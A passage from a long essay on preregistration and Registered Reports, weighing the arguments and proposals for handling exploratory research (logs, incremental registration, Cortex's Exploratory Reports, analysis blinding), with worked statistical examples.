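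Permission to explore is enough only while exploratory researchers have routes to money and publication that are about as good as those for registered work. Some journals have article types made for exploration. Chambers and Tzavella want Registered Reports to become compulsory for clinical trials, but they think it makes sense to keep them optional in basic research because exploration is so important there. They also welcome rewards for using the format. The United Kingdom's 2021 research assessment, which helps decide how much public money universities receive, listed Registered Reports as an indicator of rigour, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation requires them for some of its grants. Each such reward makes exploratory work a slightly worse career choice, even though it is still allowed.

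### How researchers rate the originality of Registered Reports

If registration pushed scientists towards safe questions, Registered Reports might look less original than other articles. Soderberg, Bottesini, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, using 29 published Registered Reports from psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports. The rest covered similar topics and appeared in the same journals around the same time.

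The team recruited 353 researchers as raters and matched them to papers by expertise. Each read one Registered Report and one comparison paper, in random order. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), the raters first read the introduction, the preliminary evidence and the methods of the paper's last study, and scored eight criteria, including the novelty of the question. They then read that study's results and discussion and scored seven more. Last, they read the title and abstract and gave four ratings, including one for overall quality.

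Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. In the table, the scale runs from −4 to +4, and a positive number means Registered Reports scored higher. The 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given the statistical model and the data.

| Criterion | Mean difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.49 |
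| Creativity | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.58 |
| Rigour of methods | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.35 |
| Rigour of analysis | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.34 |
| Overall quality | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1.02 |

The raters judged Registered Reports clearly more rigorous but saw no clear difference in originality. The intervals for novelty and creativity both include zero, which does not establish that the two groups are equally original. But a large loss is unlikely, since the bottom of the novelty interval is only a quarter of a point below zero. Chambers and Tzavella add that the results held among raters who were neutral or sceptical about the format. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports, though the Center's announcement acknowledges that papers were not randomly assigned to the format. Scrupulous authors may therefore again account for some of the gap.

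The study lacked random assignment, and it also compared only published papers, so it could miss exploration that researchers abandoned. If a laboratory drops a speculative project because it can't write a Stage 1 plan for it, and runs a tidy Registered Report instead, the tidy study may well get a good novelty score, and the dropped project appears in neither group. Matching on topic makes this harder to detect, because if the format steers researchers towards well-studied topics, the comparison papers will come from those same topics. The raters also judged only the last study in each paper. In a paper with several experiments, the last often confirms what earlier ones found unexpectedly, so the exploratory part may have gone unrated.

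So Soderberg and colleagues provide decent evidence against the charge that Registered Reports are dull, but almost none on whether the format leads scientists to explore less, as Richter and his co-authors claim. To test that claim, someone would have to follow researchers from before they choose a project and count what they start, drop and discover.

### The randomized trial

The Center for Open Science has been running a randomized trial that follows researchers in a similar way. According to the Center's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, the trial uses the Global Flourishing Study, a five-year survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers who want each year's data before the public release must submit either a preregistration or a Stage 1 Registered Report. Volunteers for the trial let the Center choose between the two at random, then answer questions about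 their project every three months.

The trial does not appear to have reported results yet. Its web page invites researchers to enrol and gives no results. The Center for Open Science's 2025 annual report, *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research*, mentions 128 new preregistrations after the survey's second wave but no findings from the trial. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, a copy of the public grant record, lists $750,000 from the US National Science Foundation for work between September 2022 and August 2026, so results may come soon.

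The trial will answer a narrower question than the critics ask. Everyone in it registers something, so it can compare Registered Reports with plain preregistration but can't compare either with free exploration. Participants analyse an existing survey, so nobody can change an experiment halfway through. They may also look at sample data before enrolling, so some of the exploration may be over before the trial begins. The Center never aimed the trial mainly at exploratory work. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) describes Registered Reports as most applicable to research that tests a hypothesis.

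The same grant pays for a second experiment, which tests a policy called Registered Revisions. When reviewers of an ordinary manuscript ask for new data or analyses, the authors write a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. In *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, Haber, Errington and colleagues (2024) explain that experiments on journal policy are rare partly because they need large samples and are hard to organise. By the end of May 2025, the seven journals in their own pilot had randomized only 24 manuscripts and reached a final decision on five, according to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. The pilot's main outcome is the time to a final decision. The other listed outcomes include how often authors report null results, but not how much they explore.

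## The view that the line between exploratory and confirmatory work is misdrawn

Critics and defenders of preregistration mostly agree that exploring and testing are different activities, separated by timing, because a test needs a hypothesis that came before the data. A smaller group of psychologists, statisticians and philosophers rejects this. They think that when a hypothesis was proposed has little bearing on how well the evidence supports it, so readers who judge results by timing will trust some weak results and discount some strong ones. Feest and Devezer (2025) point out that preregistration assumes exploratory analysis is acceptable as long as researchers label it. If the smaller group is right, that label is less informative than either critics or defenders thought.

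### Theories that are hard to vary

Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, start from the premise that science progresses when researchers find and correct faults in their theories. Good theories make this easier because they are hard to vary, meaning that they explain what they should, fit with other good theories, and can't easily be adapted to explain anything else. Researchers can adjust a flexible theory to fit almost any result, so its faults stay hidden. Szollosi and Donkin conclude that psychology's failed replications are due more to the abundance of flexible theories than to researchers blurring exploration and testing. They think reforms of method miss this problem, and they want scientists to spend more effort criticising theories by argument.

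Suppose a theory holds that stress sometimes improves memory and sometimes impairs it. A researcher registers the prediction that stress will improve memory in a certain task, and it does. Another researcher could have registered the opposite prediction from the same theory. The first researcher guessed correctly, but the result hardly supports the theory, even though the prediction was registered in advance.

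A theory that is hard to vary can give a better reason to ignore the date. Suppose a plant carries two copies of a gene for flower colour, passes one at random to each seedling, and has white flowers only if both copies are the white version. A geneticist crosses two plants that each carry one white copy. Each seedling has a ½ × ½, or one in four, chance of being white, so about 100 of 400 seedlings should be white, with a standard deviation of about 9. The geneticist counts 103. A rival theory predicts that half will be white, which means 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so it is off by almost ten standard deviations.

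The geneticist may have worked out the predicted quarter a year before the count or the evening after it. The calculation is the same either way, and nobody could have adjusted the theory to predict a third if the count had been 133. There was also only one thing to count and one way to count it. A reader who can check all this learns nothing more about the theory from a registration.

Few theories in the social sciences are like this, and some writers doubt that many ever will be. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), calls even prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices, a gross oversimplification that nobody should expect to fit reality. It recommends that researchers keep improving models they know to be imperfect instead of trying to write and test physics-like ones. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology’s Theory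 Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that putting theories into mathematical form won't help enough, because psychologists' data can't rule out enough rival theories. If these writers are right, Szollosi and Donkin's reason for ignoring dates is a good one but applies to rather few studies.

### Using the same data twice

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a more technical argument in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They dispute what some reformers have called a statistical law, that researchers may use data only once to test a hypothesis.

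On this view, a test is valid if it keeps to its stated error rate. That depends on the probability distribution of the test statistic, given whatever the researcher did with the data beforehand. Statisticians can often work out that distribution even when the researcher used the data to help choose the hypothesis. A researcher can therefore reuse data and still run a valid test, so preregistration isn't necessary for validity. It isn't sufficient either, because a researcher can preregister a test whose assumptions are false.

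Even the ordinary t-test uses the data more than once. The researcher computes the average from the sample and then uses the same sample to estimate how much the scores vary. The t-distribution already allows for this.

A more interesting example is a researcher who lets the data choose the direction of the hypothesis. The researcher compares two groups, sees which has the higher average, and then tests whether that group's population average is really higher. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.645 standard errors. But if the populations don't differ, either group may come out ahead by chance, and the researcher will always test in the favourable direction. The true error rate is therefore

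$$P(Z > 1.645) + P(Z < -1.645) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$$

where $Z$ is the difference in standard errors. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%, and this is simply the familiar two-sided test. The researcher took the hypothesis from the data and still ran a valid test, because the correction accounts for the choice. Statisticians call this conditioning on the choice.

Devezer and her co-authors checked a version of this in a million simulated replications, with no real difference between the groups. When the simulated researcher chose the direction of the test from the data and corrected for that choice, the error rate matched its nominal level. Without the correction, it doubled. They also simulated a researcher who strictly followed a registered plan that wrongly assumed normally distributed data. That test exceeded its nominal error rate at some thresholds, so a researcher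 who follows a registered plan can do worse than one who makes choices from the data and corrects for them properly.

The mathematics seems sound, and it refutes the rule as stated. It is less clear how much it helps exploratory researchers. The example involves one choice between two directions, and the correction works because everyone knows what the options were. Devezer and colleagues give a general algorithm for harder cases, but they accept that it takes intensive work to turn it into tools ordinary researchers can use, and that researchers who skip the correction get misleading results, which preregistration is supposed to prevent.

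### When an unplanned test is the better one

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, rely on use novelty, the principle in philosophy of science that a result can't support a hypothesis if the case for the hypothesis already depends on that result. Defenders of preregistration worry about this same circularity. But Rubin and Donkin argue that a result can inspire a hypothesis without becoming part of the case for it. For instance, a researcher may notice a difference between men and women, search the literature, and find an older theory that implies the difference. Because the theory's support came from elsewhere, the new result can still count in its favour.

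They add that readers can detect circular reasoning by reading the argument for the hypothesis, without knowing when anyone wrote it. An unplanned test can therefore be valid, and if it also suits the data better than the planned one, it gives more compelling evidence. Their claim is only that this can happen, not that it usually does. (The philosopher Clark Glymour had been bolder. *Glymour at the PSA* (2016) reproduces the slides of a talk he called "Exploratory Research is More Reliable Than Confirmatory Research".)

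In Rubin and Donkin's best example, a researcher registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem using a five-item scale, along with a check that the items agree with each other. They don't, probably because of item 4, which the researcher worded wrongly. Without it the scale is reliable. The researcher runs the registered test with all five items and an unplanned test with four, and the results differ. Rubin and Donkin say readers should believe the unplanned test, because the decision to drop item 4 depended on the reliability check and not on the difference between men and women.

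This is surely right, provided that the researcher would have dropped the item however that affected the comparison. Readers have some assurance of this because the plan included the reliability check. If the researcher had merely reported that one of five items was bad, readers might wonder how many other versions of the scale had produced a less convenient answer. So a plan can also make a departure from it more credible.

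Unplanned tests can also expose a mistaken conclusion. Rubin and Donkin cite McPhetres's 2019 study of whether awe increases people's interest in science. The results of the registered analyses fitted the theory, but a researcher who stopped there would have claimed too much, since exploratory analyses suggested that awe might have its effects simply because it is a positive emotion.

Some other advantages they list are more speculative. They suggest that publicly committing to a prediction makes researchers cling to it, but acknowledge that the evidence comes from studies of commitment in general, not of scientists. They also suggest that researchers who can fit a hypothesis to their results have less reason to fake data, citing a philosophical argument and an economic model.

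They are on firmer ground when they warn that people give theories credit for lucky guesses. The protein laboratory from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose that 50 of its 5,000 proteins really do change after training, and that the test detects a real change 90% of the time. The proportion of passing proteins that have really changed is then

$$\frac{50 \times 0.9}{50 \times 0.9 + 4950 \times 0.05} = \frac{45}{292.5} \approx 0.15$$

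Now suppose another researcher picks one protein at random, registers it, and finds that it passes. The chance that it has really changed is also 15%. Registration has not raised that chance, because the researcher had no reason to choose that protein.

Rubin (2017) argues that p-values keep their meaning in exploratory work if researchers correct only for repeated tests of the same null hypothesis, not for every hypothesis in the study. By this argument, each protein has its own null hypothesis and its own 5% error rate, so no correction is needed. The calculation is consistent with this, but it also shows that most of the proteins that pass are false leads, because real changes are rare. Readers should therefore still distrust the list, even though each test has a 5% error rate.

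### Testing too early

*Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) argues that psychologists often debate the quality of tests they should not have run yet. A test can inform a theory only if a sound chain of reasoning, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called the derivation chain, connects the theory to what the researcher measures. This chain requires clear concepts, valid measures, a causal account of how the concepts are related, and knowledge of the conditions under which the theory applies. In much of psychology, some of these are missing, so when a prediction fails, nobody can tell whether the theory or the measure is at fault. The paper concludes that researchers should do more of this groundwork before testing hypotheses.

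One example comes from a pilot study in rural Bangladesh, which used a standard task about sharing resources with people at different social distances. The task confused the participants, partly because it relied on the convention that quantities increase from left to right along a scale. A researcher who skipped the pilot could have registered a prediction and followed the plan exactly without learning anything about sharing.

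Their longest example is a research programme on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The researchers began with ethnography, interviews, diaries, old texts and internet videos, to find out when people have the feeling and what it is like. They then built a questionnaire and validated it in 19 countries. If an item could not be translated meaningfully into one of the languages, they removed it from every version. Their first hypothesis was that the feeling arises when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also reported it when they listened to music alone, so the researchers revised the hypothesis to require only that a relationship become more salient, for instance when something reminds people of it. Scheel and her co-authors judge that even the revised hypothesis is not ready for a confirmatory test, because nobody can yet reliably make a relationship more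 salient in the laboratory.

Most of this work does not fit a plan with a fixed hypothesis, but it was hardly aimless. Scheel and her co-authors call the division between exploratory and confirmatory research a false dichotomy, and prefer the word "nonconfirmatory" for work that strengthens the chain. They object to treating such work as a mysterious process useful only for inspiring new projects.

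However, they don't share the hostility to preregistration. They credit the reforms with revealing the problem, because researchers who had to justify a sample size found that they couldn't say how large an effect their theory predicted. Many fell back on a conventional "medium" effect or on whatever value their software suggested. Filling in a registration form can therefore alert researchers to a missing measure, although the form can't supply it.

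### What a reader cannot recover

Daniël Lakens, one of Scheel's co-authors, defends preregistration using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity. A test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably fail it if false. A false claim will probably fail a single test at the 5% level, but not if researchers run 20 tests and count a success in any of them. According to Rubin and Donkin, Lakens argued in 2019 that confirmatory tests tend to be more severe where questionable research practices are common. Scheel and colleagues similarly say that preregistration makes a test's severity more transparent, which is different from saying that it makes the test severe.

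Severity is hard to see from outside. Wagenmakers, in *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply to Devezer and her co-authors, gives the example of a drug company that combs through a list of outcomes and analyses the most impressive one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the drug works. If the company tested one outcome, a positive result should raise this to about 95%, on the same assumptions as for Jacobs's reviewer. If the company tried 20 independent outcomes, a useless drug has the 64% chance of at least one success worked out earlier. Even if a drug that works were certain to improve at least one outcome, the reader should believe only that

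$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{at least one success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.64} \approx 0.61$$

The company could publish an identical article in both cases. The geneticist's reader could check everything that mattered, but the drug company's reader lacks a number that changes the answer from 95% to 61%. A public registration supplies that number, whether it names one main outcome or lists all 20. If it lists all 20, the reader can demand a stricter threshold.

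Devezer and colleagues could reply that the company only needs to correct for its 20 tests. That is true, and possible if the number is known. Wagenmakers answers that in real exploration even the researcher doesn't know the number, because they may have rejected dozens of hypotheses just by looking at a graph, so there is nothing definite to condition on. This seems to me the strongest objection to their argument as a defence of open-ended search, though it doesn't affect their two-direction example.

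Rubin and Donkin would tell the reader to examine the argument for the hypothesis instead. But a researcher can go looking for an argument that fits a result and find one that isn't circular. The explanation from Sonnet 148 didn't rely on the random spike in Wicherts's simulation, because Shakespeare wrote the sonnet centuries earlier. Rubin and Donkin can fairly answer that this explanation is terrible and would lose to any sensible rival. Comparing explanations works well in that case, but less well in a field whose literature offers a respectable theory for almost any result, and Szollosi and Donkin say psychology has too many flexible theories. The time-stamp is therefore most useful in the fields they criticise.

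Wagenmakers adds that a registration records what the researcher found plausible before seeing the data, which people remember badly once they know the outcome. This partly answers the point about lucky guesses. Someone who bases a study on one protein out of 5,000 usually has a reason, and the plan records that reason. He also agrees that researchers can register bad plans, and he welcomes statistics in exploratory work as long as researchers acknowledge that they were exploring.

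The two camps are closer in practice than their papers suggest. Devezer and colleagues agree that preregistration helps with documentation and transparent reporting, and deny only that it makes a test valid. Devezer has used that documentation herself. According to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam student magazine, she and Joseph Bak-Coleman criticised Protzko and co-authors for not preregistering the central claim of their paper, that rigorous methods led to high rates of replication. Critics could make that case because they could compare the paper with a public registration.

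### What this leaves for anyone designing a reward

A journal, funder or hiring committee that rewards preregistration for its own sake will also reward blind guesses and vague predictions from flexible theories. It would do better to ask why the researcher expected the result and what result would have counted against the theory. It also has no good reason to penalize an unplanned analysis when readers can see every alternative the researcher tried, as they nearly can with the faulty questionnaire.

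None of the arguments against the distinction removes the need to know how many analyses researchers ran. Researchers have a motive to understate that number and may also forget it. A reward that depends on it therefore requires researchers to record their analyses as they work, whether or not they began with a hypothesis.

Rewarding only completed tests would encourage the premature testing that Scheel and her co-authors describe. Rewarding only results that replicate could reward consistent errors, as Devezer and colleagues show with a simulation. They gave one variable a strong effect on another, with a true slope of 20, and then added error to the measurement of the first variable. Such error pulls the estimated slope towards zero. When it was large enough, almost every study found no effect. A laboratory could register each of those studies, follow every plan and be rewarded for replicating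 the result, without discovering the mistake until someone checked the instrument.

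## The view that exploratory work needs its own formats

A laboratory that spends a year checking its instruments, or searching a dataset for something worth testing, has no precise plan to submit and may struggle to publish what it learns. Some reformers who support preregistration for hypothesis tests see this as a problem. They would give exploratory work its own formats, so that researchers no longer have to present it as a test or fit it into the section of a Registered Report for unplanned analyses. The proposed formats differ in how much freedom researchers keep and in whether anyone has to make a decision before seeing the results.

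### Dirnagl's log

Dirnagl models his proposal on the great sea voyages. Explorers told the monarchs who funded them where they meant to go, sent reports home along the way, and mapped the entire route, including detours and disasters. These maps made later voyages safer. Dirnagl thinks biologists could do the same with slight changes to existing formats.

Before starting work, the researcher registers the main research question, expressed as a hypothesis or a suspected mechanism, and tentative rules for planning and analysing the experiments. These rules can draw on pilot data or published studies. The researcher also keeps a log alongside the registration and updates it whenever new data come in or the team decides what to do next. The log records the reasons for keeping or omitting data, as well as lines of work that failed. Reviewers could read the log during the study, which Chambers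 and Tzavella call "rolling review", or the team could keep it as an open laboratory notebook.

Suppose a team registers the question of whether a certain protein protects brain cells after a stroke. In the first log entry, the team reports that mice without the protein do no worse than other mice. In the second, it notes that these mice have unusually few immune cells in the brain, and decides to count several types. In the third, it reports that one stain failed and that it dropped those samples. An ordinary article would probably begin with the immune cells. Dirnagl complains about a style common in top journals, where most results paragraphs open with "Next we", as though each experiment followed logically from the one before. With the log, readers could see the real order of the work and check when and why the team switched outcomes.

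This would have suited Hubel and Wiesel, who could have followed up on the moving slide at once and written the entry that evening. A complete log would also give readers the number that the drug company in Wagenmakers's example could withhold. Dirnagl admits that researchers could log their experiments selectively, but replies that they would forgo useful advice before the study starts. This is a weak deterrent, because a researcher could take the advice and then start leaving experiments out.

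Dirnagl is less clear about what a journal would promise in return. He suggests that the plan could serve as Stage 1 of a Registered Report, but under the current template editors would probably reject it as too vague. If a journal relaxed the template and the team then abandoned its registered destination, the journal would either have to publish a study that nobody had described to it or withdraw its acceptance in exactly the cases for which Dirnagl wants the log. (Continuity acceptance, the software engineering version, avoids this problem because it is a weaker promise.) Without any promise, the log makes the work transparent, but nobody judges it results-blind. Dirnagl says that the details still need working out.

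### Registering one step at a time

Researchers who can't plan a whole project can often plan its next experiment. Under incremental registration, they register one study, look at the results, and then register the next. Dirnagl regards his log as a variant of this, but a researcher may write a log entry after an experiment, whereas an incremental registration has to come before the data it covers.

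In *Refining animal research*, Bert, Heinl and colleagues (2019) describe how this works in the Animal Study Registry. Their institute, the German Centre for the Protection of Laboratory Animals, opened the registry in January 2019, and anyone in the world can register any animal study there for free. The researcher first classifies the study as exploratory or confirmatory. A confirmatory study needs a clear hypothesis, while an exploratory one needs only a research question, as specific as the researcher can make it. Free text fields allow for studies that are both.

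Bert and her co-authors recognise that exploratory researchers mostly run small series of experiments, each of which determines the direction of the next, so a detailed plan for several years may not be feasible. They recommend registering each part separately. The researcher can duplicate an earlier entry, change only what is new, and number the titles part 1, part 2 and so on. The registry locks an entry after two weeks, but the researcher can still add dated comments to explain a change or report a methodological dead end, which gives the registry something like Dirnagl's log.

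The exploratory track is otherwise similar to the confirmatory one. Both use the same form, which asks for the main endpoints, a sample size calculation and the primary statistical analysis. Physiologists who object to naming a main outcome among thousands of molecules would face much the same demand here. An experienced scientist with a prepared plan needs two to four hours to fill in the form. By the time of the 2019 article, 12 authors had registered 19 studies, including a sample entry from the registry itself. That was a very early count, but Bert and colleagues already considered it low and thought researchers would need incentives.

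Registering each step protects that step, but the sequence as a whole can still mislead readers. Suppose a laboratory has ten false leads and runs a registered test of each on new animals. By the same arithmetic as for 20 tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A reader who sees only the successful study will mistake it for a clean confirmation. The registry helps somewhat to reveal the other nine. Researchers can hide the full plan for up to five years to protect their ideas, but the title, a short summary and the institution stay public, so a reader can count the related studies if their titles are recognisable.

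Nobody peer reviews these registrations. Staff check only basic requirements, such as whether the study involves animals and whether the answers are meaningful, so the registry provides transparency but no results-blind decision. The *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* for Registered Reports provide a version with review. Authors whose finished manuscript the journal has approved can propose further experiments, which go through a new Stage 1, so reviewers judge each addition before anyone knows its results. If the journal rejects the additions, the authors can still publish the approved version. The first study must already be a precise test, so this version helps researchers who find something unexpected during a test but does little for a project that begins with an open search.

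### Exploratory Reports at *Cortex*

*Cortex*, a journal on the brain and behaviour, was among the first to offer Registered Reports. Its editors found that the format worked best for direct replications and mature questions, where earlier studies allow precise predictions. In *Exploratory Reports*, McIntosh (2017) worried that other work would lose standing if preregistered studies, marked with badges, became the preferred kind of science. He thought preregistering an exploratory study was possible in principle but could be "self-defeatingly complex and restrictive in practice". The journal therefore created a separate article type for exploratory work, the first journal to do so according to Chambers (2018).

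*Cortex* had published plenty of exploratory research before, and McIntosh cites its first five research reports of 2017 as examples. The new label was mainly meant to change what people expect of such articles. Authors would not have to invent a hypothesis, reviewers would know not to ask for a perfect story, and readers would know how the findings came about. The original scope included searches of brain imaging data, records of rare neurological conditions, and experiments with very open hypotheses. McIntosh also allowed articles that tell the "true story" of an experiment whose main finding nobody had predicted. He did not want the format used to salvage weak experiments or to publish pilot work that needed a follow-up.

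Cortex's *Exploratory Reports Guidelines* (2021) now set a wider scope. They cite the argument by Scheel and her co-authors about premature testing, and invite any work that strengthens the link between a theory and a prediction. This includes agreed definitions of a concept, tests of background assumptions, estimates of how large an effect is likely to be, and comparisons of measures and analysis methods. A researcher who discovers that a popular questionnaire measures the wrong thing can now submit that finding as an Exploratory Report.

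Authors must explain in a cover letter why their work belongs in the format. They must also submit their data and code so that reviewers can reproduce the analyses, except in rare cases where law or ethics prevents sharing. Mathôt could have submitted his unexpected eye-tracking result on these terms, along with the recordings.

The standard for publication depends on what the authors claim. McIntosh wrote that if the results are provisional, the discussion's theory and new predictions should be outstanding. He wrote that a firm conclusion needs stronger evidence than usual, because any large dataset contains shallow patterns. He considered conventional significance tests arguably meaningless in exploration and welcomed articles without p-values. The slightly milder 2021 guidelines generally require estimates of effect size and allow p-values where the study's aims and design justify them.

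Under these rules, the data and code need only reproduce the analyses that the authors report, so a researcher who tried 20 analyses could submit the code for one. Cortex does tell authors to present their data fully, and it encourages multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis and show how far the result varies. This helps readers see whether a finding depends on, say, one way of treating outliers, but not how many other questions the researcher tried to answer with the same data. Reviewers with access to the data can examine it themselves, but they can't tell from it which analyses the authors ran.

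Reviewers also see the results from the start, so the format offers transparency but no results-blind decision. This may hardly matter for some submissions. Records from a rare condition are useful to other researchers whatever patterns they contain, and an estimate of an effect is worth having even if the effect is tiny. But authors who carefully search an ordinary dataset and find nothing have no new hypothesis to offer and no promise of publication. Exploratory Reports therefore reduce the incentive for HARKing more than they reduce publication bias.

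McIntosh called the format an open-ended experiment that would depend on researchers' willingness to use it. A University of Edinburgh staff record, *Cortex (Journal)*, lists him as the journal's Exploratory Reports editor from 2017 to 2024, so the format lasted for years, but this doesn't show how many authors chose it. Authors don't have to use it, since *Cortex* also accepts exploratory studies as standard research reports. An author who expects to do better by presenting exploration as a test can still try, so Jacobs's worry about gatekeepers still applies.

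### Advice on how to search

Labelling an analysis exploratory does not tell researchers how to explore well. The psychologist Michael Höfler and his co-authors tried to provide that guidance in two linked articles. One of them, *Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022), begins by proposing a strict rule that a new analysis counts as exploratory if the researcher did not preregister it properly or if the article contradicts the plan. Höfler and his co-authors know that this will stop some researchers who worked impeccably from claiming a confirmation. They accept that because they want more control in a field where exaggerated evidence has done so much damage. Rubin and Donkin would object that some of the analyses this rule labels exploratory are better than the planned ones. Höfler and his co-authors could reply that the label need not be an insult if journals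 also publish good exploration.

The second article, Höfler, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Means to valuable exploration II*, proposes that researchers should search widely enough not to miss much, but bring only a few promising claims to publication. They illustrate this with 200 possible patterns in a dataset, of which six are real and worth knowing about. A researcher uses background knowledge to choose a narrow search that covers 26 patterns, including four of the six. A wider search would take in 24 more patterns, only one of which is real. The proportion of real patterns is then

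$$\frac{4}{26} \approx 15\% \quad \text{(narrow)} \qquad\qquad \frac{5}{50} = 10\% \quad \text{(wide)}$$

So the wider search finds slightly more but wastes more time on false leads. The numbers are invented, and a real researcher would not know them, but the example shows why even an open-ended search can benefit from planning where to look.

The researcher then filters the patterns. The most general method Höfler and his co-authors recommend is cross-validation, in which the researcher repeatedly splits a large dataset, explores one part and checks the result on the rest. The researcher can explore the first part in any way, with or without a plan. However, somebody could keep making new random splits until a favourite pattern passes. Höfler and colleagues think publishing the seed, the number that determines a random split, easily solves this. Registering the seed beforehand would be safer,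 because a researcher could otherwise try 50 seeds and publish the best one.

They also recommend smoothing, which reduces many noisy measurements to a simpler overall pattern. In one of their invented examples, a stress response varies along a stretch of DNA, with a real peak in the middle. A researcher who interprets each of 50 points separately will mistake noise for peaks, but fitting a straight line will miss the real peak.

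Trying several analyses can suggest a better hypothesis as well as test how robust the old one is. For instance, an ordinary regression might show that people on a certain diet have a higher quality of life (p = 0.001), while a method that gives less weight to extreme cases might show much weaker evidence (p = 0.450). A researcher looking for publishable evidence would be tempted to report only the first result. Höfler and his co-authors would examine the extreme cases, because the diet may help a few people a great deal and most people not at all. The researcher can then propose this as a new hypothesis and test it on other people.

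Their advice to condense results before publication is compatible with Dirnagl's wish to record everything if the article contains the few claims and a public repository contains the rest. Höfler and colleagues recommend software that automatically documents every analysis, because such a record would be harder to fill in selectively than a log written by hand. They also want researchers to preregister just the intention to explore, much as Lindsay imagined for Goodall. Editors, they argue, should require abstracts to list tested and new hypotheses separately. None of this involves results-blind review. In 2023 they were still urging journals to create sections for exploratory work, with *Cortex* as a precedent, so such sections were presumably still uncommon.

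### Analysis blinding

Researchers can also use analysis blinding, in which somebody alters the data so that the analyst can inspect them without learning the result. The analyst sees the real data only after settling on an analysis. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter made the case for this in 2015, and Gilles Dutilh, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers have argued for its use in experimental psychology.

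In a hypothetical study, three people train their grip for a month and three do not. Before the analyst sees the data, a colleague saves the original and shuffles the column of strength gains so that each gain is matched to the wrong person.

| Person | Group | Real gain (kg) | Gain the analyst sees (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained | 5 | 30 |
| B | Trained | 6 | 1 |
| C | Trained | 4 | 5 |
| D | Untrained | 2 | 6 |
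| E | Untrained | 1 | 4 |
| F | Untrained | 30 | 2 |

The analyst notices a gain of 30 kg, which is hardly possible in a month, and decides to exclude any gain above 20 kg. In the real data, the untrained group gained 11 kg on average and the trained group 5 kg, so training looks harmful. Without person F's 30 kg gain, the untrained average falls to 1.5 kg and training looks useful. An analyst who knew this could easily have found a reason to keep or drop the value, depending on the result they wanted. In the shuffled data, the value belongs to a trained person, and the analyst doesn't know which group the exclusion will favour. The analyst writes down the rule, the colleague restores the column, and the analyst runs the analysis once, without further changes.

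Blinding would remove the remaining doubt about Rubin and Donkin's self-esteem example. A colleague could shuffle the labels for men and women but keep each person's five answers together. The faulty fourth item would still be inconsistent with the others, so the researcher could find and remove it without knowing how dropping it affects the comparison between men and women. The researcher wouldn't need to have foreseen the problem or registered a reliability check.

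But the analyst can't discover a relationship that the shuffle has destroyed. If the protein laboratory shuffles the "before" and "after" labels within each person, it can see roughly how many of its 5,000 proteins appear to change by chance, and use that to improve its analysis. It can't learn which ones really change until it restores the real labels, and any search after that is ordinary exploration. The method also works only if the analyst hasn't already seen the real data and the colleague keeps it out of reach.

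Analysis blinding hides the results from the analyst. Unlike in results-blind review, the journal may know them when it decides whether to publish. A journal could combine the two by reviewing the analysis while the data are still masked.

### Which exploratory work the devices serve

The four kinds of exploratory work from the start fare rather differently under these schemes.

| Device | Work it serves best | Results-blind or transparent |
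|---|---|---|
| Dirnagl's log | Open-ended search, chance discovery, method development | Transparent; results-blind only if a journal accepts the destination in advance |
| Incremental registration | Following up a chance discovery; search in small steps | Results-blind at each step if a journal reviews it, otherwise transparent |
| Animal Study Registry, exploratory track | Open-ended search and method development with animals | Transparent |
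| Exploratory Reports | Open-ended search, chance discovery, method development, some theory building | Transparent |
| Höfler and colleagues' guidance | Open-ended search of data, revising a theory | Transparent |
| Analysis blinding | Developing or repairing an analysis | Analyst blind to the results; journal not necessarily |

Several of the devices assume that exploring means analysing data. Höfler and colleagues explicitly define exploration as a set of analytical methods for creating and changing hypotheses, though they acknowledge that the word usually covers more. Feest and Devezer object that this definition is too narrow, because it encourages scientists to take the data as given instead of asking how they were produced and whether they are sound. Hubel built his electrode before he had any data to analyse, so neither cross-validation nor a shuffled column would have helped him.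 A log could have recorded his failed versions. *Cortex* now accepts some work on methods, although its examples concern tasks, measures and analyses more than hardware.

Theory building gets the least from these reforms. *Cortex* welcomes agreed definitions and tests of assumptions in its guidelines, and a theorist could log each version of a model with the reason for changing it. But someone who builds a theory from published findings already knows the results it has to explain, so nobody can mask them. The theorist may also have no new data to share. Reviewers would have to ask how easily the theorist could have adapted the theory to different findings, which Szollosi and Donkin want them to do anyway.

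## Whether an exploratory project can be judged before its results are known

Dirnagl's log and *Cortex*'s Exploratory Reports let readers see how a search went, but neither requires anyone to accept the project before its results are known. Registered Reports can require this because a good test is worth reading about whatever its result. But much of the value of a search or a new method lies in what it produces. If a laboratory builds a new microscope and sees nothing new through it, fewer people will want to read its paper than if it had discovered a new type of cell, even if the work was just as hard.

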